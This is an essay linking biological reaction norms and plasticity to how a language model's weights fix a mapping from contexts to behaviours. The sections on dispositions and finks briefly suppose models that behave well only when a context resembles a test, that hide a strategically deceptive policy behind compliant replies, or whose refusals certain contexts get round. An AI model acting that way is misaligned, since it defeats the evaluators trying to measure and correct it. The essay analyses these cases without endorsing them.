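# Reaction norms and phenotypic plasticity as models of what a neural network's weights fix

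## Reaction norms in biology, and the parts of a language model

In biology, a reaction norm is the relation between the environments an organism may meet and the characteristics it develops in them. Organisms with the same genes can develop different bodies and behaviour depending on food, temperature or danger. Biologists have used the concept since 1909. It has since become a model for artificial neural networks, on the proposal that the weights a network learns in training fix how its behaviour depends on its input, rather than fixing a single behaviour.

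An organism's genotype is its inherited genetic makeup. Its phenotype is its observable characteristics, including size, shape, colour, physiology and behaviour. Its environment is everything else that acts on it while it develops and lives, such as the warmth of a nest or chemicals in pond water.

The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen coined the words genotype and phenotype after years of breeding barley and beans. He let plants fertilise themselves to obtain pure lines, lineages whose members share one genotype. According to Peirson's *Wilhelm Johannsen's Genotype-Phenotype Distinction*, a plant's line predicted the character of its seeds better than its mother's characteristics did. Johannsen concluded that parents hand down a disposition rather than their characteristics, and that each generation develops its characteristics afresh from that disposition under the conditions it meets.

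### Woltereck's water fleas

Richard Woltereck, a zoologist at Leipzig, disagreed with Johannsen about evolution and used Johannsen's own pure-line method to argue against him. Johannsen held that heritable differences arise only in jumps, and that the environment has no part in directing them. Woltereck tested this on *Daphnia*, the water flea, a freshwater crustacean a few millimetres long. A female can reproduce without fertilisation, so she can found a pure line alone. He published the results in the *Verhandlungen der Deutschen Zoologischen Gesellschaft* (1909), the proceedings of the German Zoological Society.

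The main trait Woltereck measured was head height as a percentage of shell length. In many races the head grows into a tall, thin crest, the "helmet", in summer and stays low and round in winter. He found that food mattered more than water temperature, which earlier researchers had thought caused the change. Well-fed animals at 6–10 °C grew higher heads than poorly fed animals at 30 °C.

He therefore held temperature, light and water quality the same across his cultures and varied only the dose of green algae. For exact trials he mixed the food solution anew every day and moved the animals into it, since the algae multiply and the water fleas eat them. The poor ration kept the animals alive and breeding weakly, with one or two eggs each. The rich ration turned the water green. Animals on the same ration still differed somewhat, which he attributed mainly to how many eggs had developed at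 once, so he measured many animals of the same age and took the mean. Plotting mean head height against the quantity of algae gave one curve for each line. Three local races of *Hyalodaphnia cucullata*, which zoologists now place in *Daphnia*, gave these results at 18–20 °C:

| Race, by place of origin | Poor food | Medium food | Rich food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moritzburg | low, round head | high helmet | high helmet |
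| Borsdorf | low, round head | low helmet | about as high as Moritzburg |
| Kospuden | low, round head | no helmet | head only slightly raised |

Woltereck expected a mutation to shift the whole curve up or down by roughly the same amount at every ration, and he had seen one such case, an inherited lengthening of the beak in another species. The three races did not fit that pattern. Moritzburg and Borsdorf animals looked nearly alike when starved and nearly alike when overfed, but differed strongly at rations in between. The difference between these two races therefore can't be given as a single number, and the same is true of any genotypes whose curves are not parallel.

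A second pair of races, from the upper and lower lakes at Lunz, shows that the result can depend on the range of conditions an experimenter tries. The lower lake is poor in food and the upper lake richer. When Woltereck exchanged their natural feeding conditions, the two races still differed. They came to resemble each other only when he went beyond anything the lakes offered, starving one and fattening the other. In some races, the first generations to hatch from resting eggs in spring grew lower heads than later generations did on the same ration, so head height depended on an internal state that changes over the year as well as on food and temperature.

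Woltereck also concluded that the environment had produced these inherited differences. Brehm (1910), in a review of *Weitere experimentelle Untersuchungen über Artveränderung*, described the strongest evidence. Animals from the lower lake that were overfed for a short time regained their old form at the next moult after returning to their old conditions. After some months of overfeeding, only the young regained it, and slowly. Eventually the new form persisted under the old conditions. Johannsen was not persuaded. He thought a smooth gradation among phenotypes was compatible with abrupt changes in the underlying genotype. His reasoning holds, because a mutation need not shift a curve evenly. The concept of the reaction norm remained in use after the argument that had led Woltereck to it was abandoned.

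### From a bundle of curves to one curve

Woltereck called each graph a phenotype curve (*Phänotypenkurve*) and used *Reaktionsnorm* for the full set of relations that such curves express for one trait of one line. Measuring head height alone at three rations, three temperatures and three stages in the sequence of generations already requires 27 cultures, and this leaves out all intermediate values as well as the salt and gas content of the water. He wrote that a complete set would contain almost infinitely many curves. He also allowed a single curve to be called a "partial" reaction norm, but he did not consider a trait a known quantity unless it had been measured on at least three rations.

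Later accounts don't all describe this definition the same way. Crews, Weisberg and Sarkar (2015), in *Hazards inherent in interdisciplinary behavioral research*, take the totality to cover the curves of all the genotypes studied, whereas Woltereck ties it to a single trait and gives each line its own norm. Peirson, in *Richard Woltereck's Concept of Reaktionsnorm*, describes the full range of potentialities latent in a genotype. This is closer, but it could be confused with a reaction range, which is only the upper and lower limits of what a genotype can produce. The Moritzburg and Borsdorf races had nearly the same range of head heights but plainly different norms.

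Woltereck went on to equate the genotype of a trait with its inherited reaction norm. On this view, an animal inherits the whole set of responses through the egg, including those that no animal in its lineage has recently shown. Johannsen accepted this almost entirely. *Genotype by environment interaction and breeding for robustness in livestock* (Rauw and Gomez-Raya, 2015) reprints a 1911 passage in which he called the German term "very appropriate" and "nearly synonymous" with genotype. The two were easier to equate then because nobody knew what genes consisted of, and Johannsen declined to guess, so a genotype was known only through its effects. Today a genotype is a DNA sequence that a laboratory can read without growing the organism, but biologists must still determine the reaction norm by experiment.

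In the 1920s, the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky described a mutation in the fruit fly *Drosophila funebris* that deforms the abdomen only in flies raised on moist food. On dry food the flies looked normal for generations, but the deformity returned when their offspring were given moist food. As Crews and colleagues recount, Dobzhansky reasoned that the flies had inherited the same reaction norm throughout, and that a mutation is a change in such a norm.

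Current usage is narrower than Woltereck's. A reaction norm now usually means one genotype's curve for one trait along one environmental variable. Voelkl and Würbel (2021), in *A reaction norm perspective on reproducibility*, define it as a function that assigns to each state of the environment the expected value of the trait. With the genotype written out, this is

h_g(e) = E(Y | g, e)

where g is the genotype, e the environment, Y the trait, and E the expected value, the mean over many individuals with that genotype in that environment. With two environmental variables the curve becomes a surface, and with more it becomes something nobody can draw, which is one reason biologists seldom go that far.

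The simplest norm is flat, with the same expected value a in every environment, so h_g(e) = a. A sloped norm has the form h_g(e) = a + b·e, where b is the change in the trait per unit change in the environment. A curved norm has a slope that varies with the environment. In the Borsdorf race, for example, head height changed little from poor to medium food and rose steeply after that. A switch-like norm is nearly flat at one level, rises or falls within a narrow range of environments, and is nearly flat again at another level. A norm may also be flat over the tested range and steep outside it.

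The choice of variable matters as much as the shape. Woltereck plotted helmet size against food. Biologists later found that *Daphnia cucullata* also responds to a chemical that predatory midge larvae release into the water. The animals grow larger helmets when the larvae are present, which protect them from being eaten but make them swim less nimbly. An experiment that varies only the algae the animals eat, in water without midge larvae, cannot detect that response.

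### Plasticity, and traits that come in two forms

Phenotypic plasticity is the capacity of one genotype to produce different phenotypes in different environments. A genotype is plastic for a trait if its reaction norm for that trait is not flat, whether or not the response benefits the organism. In *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity in nematode feeding structures*, Sommer, Dardiry and colleagues (2017) attribute much of the long controversy over plasticity to biologists grouping unlike cases together. A plastic response can be adaptive or mere damage, and it can be permanent or reversible. A water flea's helmet, for example, can shrink from one moult to the next when food runs short.

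Where the alternatives are discrete, biologists speak of polyphenism. In crocodiles and many turtles the temperature of the eggs during incubation decides the sex of the embryo. Crews and colleagues describe how temperature in the turtle acts on a network of genes common to both sexes and sends it towards testes or towards ovaries. To write such a trait as a reaction norm, code one form as 1 and the other as 0. The expected value is then a probability:

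h_g(e) = P(Y = 1 | g, e)

For the turtle, this is the probability that an egg incubated at temperature e becomes female. The norm can pass smoothly through 0.5 even though every hatchling is either male or female.

The roundworm *Pristionchus pacificus* shows why the probability matters. Each worm develops either a wide mouth with two teeth, suited to preying on other worms, or a narrow mouth with one tooth, suited to eating bacteria, and it cannot change afterwards. Starvation and crowding influence which form it takes. But Sommer and colleagues report that even among genetically identical worms kept under fixed laboratory conditions, 70 to 90 per cent develop the wide mouth and the rest develop the narrow one. Genotype and environment set the probability of each form, and chance determines which one a particular worm develops. If the wide mouth is scored as 1 and the narrow mouth as 0,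 an expected value of 0.8 correctly describes this population, but each worm in it scores either 0 or 1.

The odds depend on genes. Worms with a defect in the gene *eud-1* all develop the narrow mouth, and worms with a defect in *nhr-40* all develop the wide one. In both cases the mouth is normal, so the mutations determine which form develops without changing the form itself, at least in the conditions of the experiments. In 1965 the botanist Anthony Bradshaw proposed, from comparisons of related plants, that the plasticity of a trait is under its own genetic control, separate from the control of the trait. These mutants are good evidence for his idea.

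### The parts of a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that can use all the earlier tokens when processing each token.

The weights are the network's numerical parameters, often many billions of them, and they determine how it computes an output from an input. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay constant while people use the model. The context is all the input the model receives when it produces an output: standing instructions from a developer, the conversation so far, documents, and the results of tools such as a web search.

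The network's computation ends in probabilities, and a separate step turns these into text. Software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the context, and runs the network again for the next. This is sampling. For weights w, context c and an output y made up of tokens y₁ to y_n, the probability of the whole output is the product of the steps:

P_w(y | c) = P_w(y₁ | c) × P_w(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × P_w(y_n | c, y₁, …, y_{n−1})

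Because each token is drawn at random, the same weights and context can produce different texts on different runs, and an early token can affect everything after it. A setting called temperature, unrelated to the physical temperature in the water flea example, controls how random the draw is. The network gives each candidate token a score z, and the sampling software makes the token's probability proportional to exp(z/T). At T = 1, the software uses the network's own probabilities. As T approaches 0, it picks the highest-scoring token almost every time. The person or program running the model chooses T, and the choice doesn't change the weights.

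Training usually has two phases. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The result, a base model, can continue text of almost any kind but is an unreliable assistant. In post-training, developers turn the base model into a reliable assistant by training it on examples of good answers. They then commonly use reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more probable if they score well with human raters, other models or automatic checks. Fine-tuning means continuing to train existing weights, typically on a smaller and more selective set of data. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, and a customer or researcher can fine-tune a finished model again, but any of these steps produces a new set of weights.

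A model can also pick up a task from its context with no change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. If the context lists a dozen invented words with their English meanings and then gives a sentence made of them, a capable model will translate the sentence, although no such language appeared in its training. Without the list, it can no longer do so. In-weight learning stores a solution in the weights during training, which is how a model can name the capital of France when the context contains only the question.

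## The claim that weights fix a mapping from contexts to behaviours

Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) also use water fleas to extend the idea to transformers. *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers* compares a *Daphnia* that grows a helmet when it detects a predator's chemicals with a transformer whose output changes with its prompt. In both cases something constant, the genotype or the weights, combines with something variable to produce the result. Ku and colleagues take this as a premise, and their experiments test when training makes a network rely on its context and when on its weights. When stated precisely, part of the premise is close to a definition and part can be measured.

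### The claim in symbols

Let W be the weights of a model and D its decoding rule, the procedure that turns the network's probabilities into text. The claim is that W and D together assign to every context c one probability distribution over outputs, P_W(y | c). This assignment over all contexts is the context-to-behaviour mapping. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) uses the same kind of object, in which each context has its own probability distribution over complete replies while the parameters stay fixed.

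A trait enters as a scoring rule T that gives every output a number. The model's reaction norm for that trait is

h(c) = E[T(y) | c] = Σ_y T(y) · P_W(y | c)

The norm keeps one number per context and discards the rest of the output distribution. Dixon gives an invented clinical example in which a model can reply "urgent review" or "immediate escalation", which express the same judgement. Their probabilities are 0.45 and 0.15 under one wording of the prompt, and 0.20 and 0.40 under an equivalent wording. The output distributions therefore differ, and so does the most probable phrase. But a trait that scores either phrase as 1 and everything else as 0 has the value 0.60 in both contexts, so its norm is flat between them.

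As an example, let T(y) be 1 if the reply agrees with a false statement in the user's message and 0 otherwise, so that h(c) is the rate of agreement. Suppose the model answers with a single token, "agree" or "disagree". The probabilities below are made up, and τ is the sampling temperature, since T already denotes the trait.

| Context | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the user quotes the statement and asks if it is true | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0 |
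| B: the user says they believe the statement | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0 |
| C: the user says they teach the subject and rejects a correction | 0.70 | 0.84 | 1 |

All three columns come from one set of weights. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the two probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, so the 0.30 in context B becomes 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 0.16. Near a temperature of zero, the graded norm becomes a switch. The weights therefore fix the mapping only in combination with a decoding rule.

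### The argument

The argument for the claim has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The weights stay constant while the model is in use.
2. The probability of an output depends on the weights, the context and the decoding rule.
3. The same weights, under the same decoding rule, behave differently in different contexts.
4. So the weights alone fix no single behaviour. Given a decoding rule, they fix a mapping.

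Premise 1 is true of a file of weights but less reliably true of a product. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that cloud providers may silently put a new version of the weights behind an unchanged model name. Someone who measures context B in March and context C in June may then be plotting two models on one curve. The premise would be false for a system that kept learning while in use, which would need a separate reaction norm for each moment.

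The second premise follows from how the network computes, which Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe in *The Token Not Taken*. The network turns the context into a vector (a list of numbers) and scores each candidate token by how well that vector matches another vector stored for the token in the weights. The stored vectors stay the same while the context's vector changes, so a token can score high in one context and low in another. If the state R of the random number generator and the numerical details of the computation are also fixed, the output is fully determined: y = D(P_W(· | c), R).

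Premise 3 is empirical. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) held the parameters, task input, decoding and output format constant in three small models and varied only the instructions. In one task the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and the instructions drew attention to one of these relations. In others the models checked claims against evidence or answered questions that need several facts. The instructions measurably changed the labels the models chose, the evidence they picked and how their answers and supporting facts went together.

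That establishes the premise for those traits, but it doesn't show that every trait varies. If a trait's norm were flat across all contexts, the weights would fix a single behaviour for that trait, so the conclusion holds only for traits that vary with context.

### What else has to stay constant

A difference between two outputs is evidence of context dependence only if nothing else differed. Much of what can differ is in parts of the context the user can't see: the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions), the list of available tools, retrieved documents and stored memories. Identical messages can therefore reach the model in different contexts. Hydari and Iqbal recommend that testers freeze the whole constructed context, or record and replay it. Testers also need to control the decoding settings, as the temperature columns above show.

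Arithmetic is a less obvious source of variation. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly affects the sum. Servers process users' requests in batches, and a different batch can change the order. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) credits He and Thinking Machines Lab with identifying this as the main reason outputs vary even at temperature 0. *Stochastic CHAOS* cites repeated runs at that setting in which accuracy on the same tests varied by double-digit percentages.

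The size of the effect depends on the token's probability. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities across several processors and batch sizes and found negligible variation near 0 or 1 but significant variation between 0.2 and 0.8. In the worked example, the probability in context A would hardly change, while those in B and C lie in the affected range. Since one changed token can alter the rest of a reply, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran its tests under 12 runtime configurations and recorded where replies to the same question first diverged.

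It is less clear how much this matters for a reaction norm. *Beyond Reproducibility* concludes that benchmark differences between models are more likely to reflect their underlying probabilities or the length of their replies than numerical noise. That is reassuring for averages over many runs, but the double-digit swings are still a concern. A tester can repeat each context under several configurations and report the spread, or use software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of the batch.

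The behaviour of agents, which act through tools over many steps, also depends on the outside world. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support agent that handles a refund dispute. It may ask a clarifying question in one run and look up the account first in another, and the result becomes part of the context for the next step. The weights fix the mapping for each step, but the course of the whole run also depends on what the database returns, which can change between runs even if the random seed is fixed. Whether to count the software around the model along with the weights is a separate question.

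### Is the claim trivial?

One objection is that this claim is trivial, because every function maps inputs to outputs. The circuits of a pocket calculator fix a mapping from key presses to displays, and we can say so without a theory of reaction norms. The objection is right about the mere existence of the mapping, since it would be strange if none existed once "context" means everything the model receives and the output is a probability distribution.

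The usual reply is that the claim changes what a statement about a model's traits has to contain. Suppose a test of the model above, at temperature 1, draws 80 per cent of its contexts from A, 15 per cent from B and 5 per cent from C. The measured rate of agreement with false statements is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.15 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70, or about 11 per cent. In a service where the shares are 30, 40 and 30 per cent, the rate is about 34 per cent. Neither figure is a mistake, and the weights and the norm are the same in both. With q(c) for the share of each context, both figures are instances of

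average trait = Σ_c q(c) · h(c)

Voelkl and Würbel make the same distinction for laboratory animals, using one function for the reaction norm and another for how often each environment occurs. According to this reply, "the model is honest" is incomplete until the speaker specifies a trait, a range of contexts and how much weight each context gets.

The reply succeeds against bare percentages, but it would go too far as a complaint against all plain trait words. People call a glass fragile without listing forces, and their hearers assume ordinary handling. If a norm is flat over the ordinary range of contexts, the weighting makes no difference, because every weighted average of a constant is that constant. A calculator's accuracy is flat in this way, so people can call it accurate without specifying which sums they type. "The model is honest" is therefore incomplete to the extent that the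 norm for honesty varies over the contexts that matter, and only measurement can establish how much it varies.

### Dispositions, finks and masks

Philosophers have long argued over dispositions, which are properties that consist in what a thing would do. For example, a glass is fragile even while it sits untouched on a shelf. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), the simplest account is the conditional analysis: an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C occurred. Each entry in a model's mapping supports a similar conditional that includes a probability. For instance, if a user said they believed the false statement, the model above would agree with probability 0.30.

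In *Multi-track dispositions*, Vetter (2013) argues that no single conditional captures an ordinary disposition. A glass can show its fragility when a spoon hits it, when it falls or when a soprano sings at it. A single conditional fails even if we consider only blows. Suppose one vase breaks at any force of 5 newtons or more and a more delicate one at 1 newton or more, and both count as fragile. "It would break if struck with at least 1 newton" is false of the sturdier vase, which survives 2 newtons. "It would break if struck with at least 5 newtons" is true of both, but it doesn't cover the delicate vase breaking at 2 newtons, which surely shows its fragility. Vetter concludes that a disposition whose trigger comes in degrees needs infinitely many conditionals. One conditional is enough only for something as specific as breaking when struck with exactly 8.35 newtons.

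Pressure from a user comes in degrees, as force does. People may call two models sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree, even if one gives way only to an insistent expert and the other to a mild hint, so no single threshold fits both. One fully specified context corresponds to the blow of exactly 8.35 newtons, and the reaction norm maps every such context to the model's behaviour in it.

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that an object is disposed to do M in C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the fully specific cases of C. This allows one vase to be more fragile than another, but there are infinitely many cases and it is hard to say how to weigh them. A language model has only finitely many contexts, because it accepts them only up to some maximum length. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of 20 tokens. Nearly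 all of these are gibberish, so counting every context equally would still be useless. A context distribution specifies how much each context counts, but somebody has to choose the distribution.

Vetter prefers to define dispositions by what an object can do, without using conditionals. This rules out almost no behaviour for a language model, because unrestricted sampling at temperature 1 gives every token a nonzero probability, so the model can produce any text. Models differ in how often they produce a given text and in which contexts.

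The best-known counterexamples to the conditional analysis involve interference. C. B. Martin imagined a dead electrical wire attached to a device, an electro-fink, that makes the wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would conduct if touched, even though it is now dead. A reversed version of the device would make a live wire dead at the moment of contact. A fink is a case in which the test conditions create or remove the disposition. A mask leaves the disposition in place but blocks its expression, as when packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking.

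Constant weights rule out a fink inside the model, because the context is an input to the mapping and supplying it can't alter the mapping. A fink would need something outside the model, such as a service that recognises test requests and passes them to a different set of weights, so that the tester gets an accurate norm for the wrong model.

Masks are easier to build. For example, a filter that deletes agreeing replies before the user sees them leaves P_W unchanged. A system prompt instruction never to agree with falsehoods instead moves the model to another point on its norm, because the instruction is part of the context. Likewise, a model that behaves well only when its context resembles a test keeps its disposition during the test. Its norm has one value in such contexts and another elsewhere.

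Philosophers disagree about whether an object can have a disposition if something within the object would prevent the disposition from showing. Sungho Choi describes a thing that has the microstructure of a fragile glass but also a built-in property that would remove this microstructure whenever the thing was struck. He denies that it is fragile, while Clarke, Fara and others reject the general view behind his verdict. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests, whose weights still hold the knowledge needed to answer them, is a comparable case. If the mapping is what matters, nothing is left to dispute once we know that the model refuses in ordinary contexts and answers in any that get round the refusal.

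Choi and Gundersen defend the conditional analysis by including the absence of interference in the circumstances. On their view, a packed glass is disposed to break when struck without its packing. Specifying a model's whole context likewise accounts for interference. Friend's *Structural Equations and Analysis of Dispositions* reaches a similar result with structural equations, which express an outcome as a function of several variables and can represent masks, multiple triggers and degrees together.

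A known danger of this strategy is that it can become circular. If "normal conditions" comes to mean the conditions in which the glass breaks, then "the glass would break under normal conditions" means only that it would break unless it didn't. "Honest in normal use" becomes just as empty if a tester excludes as abnormal every context in which the model deceived someone. The tester therefore has to name the range of contexts before seeing the results.

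### The mapping and the structure behind it

A network's disposition might be the mapping from contexts to behaviours or whatever inside the network produces that mapping. The same choice arises for fragility. The causal basis of an object's fragility is the microstructure that, together with a blow, is enough to make it break or, where chance is involved, to give it the relevant chance of breaking. David Armstrong identified fragility with this basis. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson objected that fragile things differ inside, since some have an irregular atomic structure and others have weak bonds between molecules. Prior and Jackson went on to develop the view that being fragile is having some basis or other that plays the right role.

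Neural networks provide exact cases of different structures with one mapping. Take the function 3 · max(0, 2x), a network with one hidden unit. Double the inner weight and halve the outer one, and the result is 1.5 · max(0, 4x), which has the same value for every x. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey such changes. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections also leaves the function unchanged, so a layer of only ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. Transformers have further symmetries in attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another. It depends on two weight matrices, W_Q and W_K, only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, and for any invertible matrix g

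(W_Q g⁻¹)(W_K gᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

Knowing the complete mapping would not identify the weights. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) notes earlier results in which the function determines the network only under certain conditions, and even then only up to symmetries like these. Weights therefore can't be equated with their mapping in the way Woltereck equated the genotype with its reaction norm.

Two such networks can behave identically in use but respond differently to further training. If a is the outer weight and b the inner weight, the function for positive x is a · b · x. A small step of gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the product ab by an amount proportional to a² + b². That sum is 13 for the first network and 18.25 for the second, so the same training example changes the second network's function more.

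Internal structure also matters because nobody tests every context. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) observes that the same compliant reply can come from a stable representation of the relevant value, a heuristic tied to signs of evaluation, or a strategically deceptive policy. Unlike the rescaled networks, which agree in every context, these can produce the same behaviour in the tested contexts and differ in others. Evidence about the computation may help to tell them apart.

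It seems best, then, to use "disposition" for the mapping, or some region of it, and to treat the internal structure as its explanation. A disposition in this sense does not explain the model's behaviour. Saying that a model agreed with a falsehood because its norm is high in such contexts is no more helpful than saying that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", an explanation Molière mocked. An explanation of the behaviour has to come from the computation or from the training that produced it.

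### Beliefs and desires as dispositions

Some philosophers hold that beliefs and desires are themselves dispositions. On Robert Stalnaker's version, people desire something when they are disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if their beliefs were true. They believe something when they are disposed to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if that belief and their others were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, call such accounts narrow because they don't mention conscious experience, and argue that language agents satisfy them. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also look for dispositions to act, along with internal representations.

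A language agent combines a language model with software that records observations, goals and plans as text. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues described in 2023. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like and worked the answers into its plans. Little apart from that goal unifies these conversations.

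In this example the desire depends on text outside the weights. The agents in Smallville used the same language model, gpt3.5-turbo, and one of them became a party planner because of its description and memory. The weights make party-planning behaviour likely when the context contains this goal. A dispositionalist can accept this, but should then ascribe the desire to the whole agent, which consists of the weights and the text files together.

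Critics can reply that the right behaviour isn't enough for belief. Eric Schwitzgebel counts dispositions to have conscious experiences among those that make up a belief, so a system without experience would be at most a borderline believer. Psychofunctionalists, who define mental states by their roles in human cognition, may deny that language agents have beliefs at all. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that few theories of belief require consciousness. Measuring a reaction norm could not settle this dispute, because the two sides can agree on every value of the norm and still disagree about whether the system has beliefs.

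Another objection, which bears directly on the mapping, is that dispositions add up to a belief only if they fit together. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists coherence among the conditions for an internal representation to count as a belief. The model in the worked example accepts a false statement 4 per cent of the time in one context and 70 per cent in another, so it is hard to say what it believes.

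Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned coherence into a test. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three domains, one of which was deciding whether a patient needs testing for kidney disease, and asked for 16 different outputs on each case. Some prompts asked for a probability, some for a decision, and some offered a bet at stated odds. If the model acts on a belief, one number per case should predict all the answers. For yes-or-no choices Smolin and Wilder used

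logit P(a_j = 1 | z) = α_j + β_j · logit(z)

where z is the inferred belief between 0 and 1, a_j is the choice in response to prompt j, α_j and β_j are constants fitted for that prompt, and logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)). They inferred z from some of the answers and predicted the rest. For highly capable models the predictions put answers in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of their variance. Weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second number per case brought no detectable improvement.

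This also weakens the charge of triviality, since the mere existence of a mapping gives no reason to expect 16 answers to move together. It only partly answers the coherence objection, because the prompts varied the question about each case but not the facts, so they didn't test whether a belief survives an insistent user. Smolin and Wilder also let models reason for a while, started separate continuations from that point and compared the beliefs they inferred in each. The beliefs changed meaningfully during the reasoning. An instance, meaning the weights with one particular context, can therefore hold a belief that it would be misleading to ascribe to the underlying model.

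Other philosophers assign beliefs to personas, the characters a model can take on. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports David Chalmers's comment that such entities would be "less persistent than model instances but more psychologically unified". Instances and personas both involve some context or family of contexts. On a dispositionalist account, the weights alone could count as having a belief only where the model's answers stay the same across contexts, as they might when it is asked for the capital of France.

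## Which part of an AI system corresponds to the genotype

Ku and colleagues treat a network's weights as its genotype and the context as its environment. Other writers treat the training code as the genotype, or keep the weights as the genotype but count the whole learned function as the phenotype. A reaction norm describes how one genotype responds to its environment, so choosing a different part of the system as the genotype changes which response the norm describes.

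### Weights, training code or the learned function

The weights can be treated as the genotype because they stay constant during use while the context changes. The architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections) also stays constant, and the weights do nothing without it, so it belongs with them.

If weights are the genotype, training seems to replace evolution. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* proposes a different match, using a program that learns to play Pac-Man. The human genome corresponds to the code for training and running the program, learning within a lifetime corresponds to training, and an adult's thought and action correspond to the trained player. Engineers replace evolution because they write the code. The essay argues that people are good at designing learning algorithms, which rest on a few general principles, and that they let the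 algorithm learn the complicated details of the world.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) makes a similar comparison in a dispute about AI risk. Pope argues that each person learns afresh, so ancestral and modern humans are the results of separate training runs on different data, rather than one trained system in two environments. He is answering the argument that evolution trained humans to reproduce in an ancestral environment, that humans now pursue other things, and that AI systems may likewise depart from their training once in use. He also estimates that a brain making two updates a second performs about 1.2 billion of them in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Nobody trains language models with such a large gap between an inner and an outer process.

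In Pope's version, the training data are the environment. The reaction norm of a piece of training code then maps each possible dataset to the expected traits of the network it would produce, and measuring one point on it requires a whole training run. Two networks trained with the same code and data but different random starting weights would share a genotype, like two genetically identical roundworms that develop different mouths in the same dish, whereas they would have different genotypes if the weights were the genotype.

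Pope's objection is a good argument against inferring how AI will behave from how humans turned out. It is a much weaker argument against treating weights as the genotype here, because a reaction norm needs only something constant and something that varies, whether or not training resembles natural selection.

The personal notes *Fruit of Preterition*, written with Claude, keep the parameters as the genome and treat the network's output as the phenotype. If z lists the outputs for every context, then z is the entire learned function, and the reaction norm itself becomes the phenotype. The notes connect this to Russell Lande's equation for the evolution of several traits at once:

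Δz̄ = Gβ, with G = J M Jᵀ

Here z̄ is the vector of the population's average traits, β measures how strongly selection favours an increase in each, and G describes how the traits vary together genetically. J gives the change in each trait per unit change in each gene or parameter, and M describes how mutations vary. If mutations affect all parameters equally and independently, G reduces to JJᵀ, which machine-learning researchers call the neural tangent kernel. The same matrix determines how a small step of gradient descent changes a network's outputs.

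For example, an invented network might have parameters a and b, and output a in context 0 and a + b in context 1. The rows of J are then (1, 0) and (1, 1), so JJᵀ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). Pressure to raise the output only in context 0 raises it equally in both contexts. Pressure to raise it only in context 1 raises it half as much in context 0 as in context 1. Counting the whole reaction norm as the phenotype makes these side effects easy to see, although the equation is accurate only for small steps.

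| | Weights as genotype | Training code as genotype | Learned function as phenotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype | weights | code and architecture | weights |
| What varies | context | training data | weights, during training |
| Phenotype | behaviour in one context | the trained network | behaviour across all contexts |
| Question it answers | How would this model behave in another context? | What would this code produce from other data? | How does a change in weights alter the whole mapping? |

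### What passes from parent to offspring

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) describes one system in which the genome is a string of text and another in which it is the network's weights. In the string system, software runs the string as a program, which builds a small transformer and trains it on the same string until the network has nearly memorised it. The software then prompts the network with "Let there be life!" and samples a reply, which becomes the offspring's genome, and the cycle starts again with new weights. In this system, training is development, and the weights are part of a body that each generation builds anew.

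The first ancestor's string was 1,791 bytes long, and its network had about 1.2 million parameters. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of the 20 offspring were exact copies, and every change in the others broke the program. To test whether offspring inherit harmless changes, Hintze added comments, which the network copies but the computer never executes. In one offspring "ever" had become "evs." in a comment, and all 20 of its own offspring had the same error. In a population of 100 that began with a deliberately poor copier, selection raised the share of exact copies from 5.5 to 92 per cent over 16 generations.

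The second system reverses the roles, so the weights are the genome and the string the network writes is the phenotype. That string is a program that loads the parent's weights, changes a few at random and saves the result as the offspring. It also contains a controller for a simple game of catching falling blocks, and organisms with better controllers leave more offspring. A sampling error in the string can spoil an organism's play or the way it builds its offspring, but the offspring inherits only the weights and writes its own string.

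These populations adapted poorly. The ancestor's controller handled half of the trials correctly, and surviving organisms averaged only 57 to 60 per cent. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out. Twelve others at that rate stopped evolving because a mutation had led the organisms to write the line that alters the weights as a comment, so they copied their weights exactly from then on.

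Both systems contain a transformer, its weights and a string, so weights are not a genotype simply because they are weights. In the string system, a sampling error is a heritable mutation, but in the other system it affects only the individual in which it occurs. This suggests that a genotype is whatever passes to the offspring along with any changes to it.

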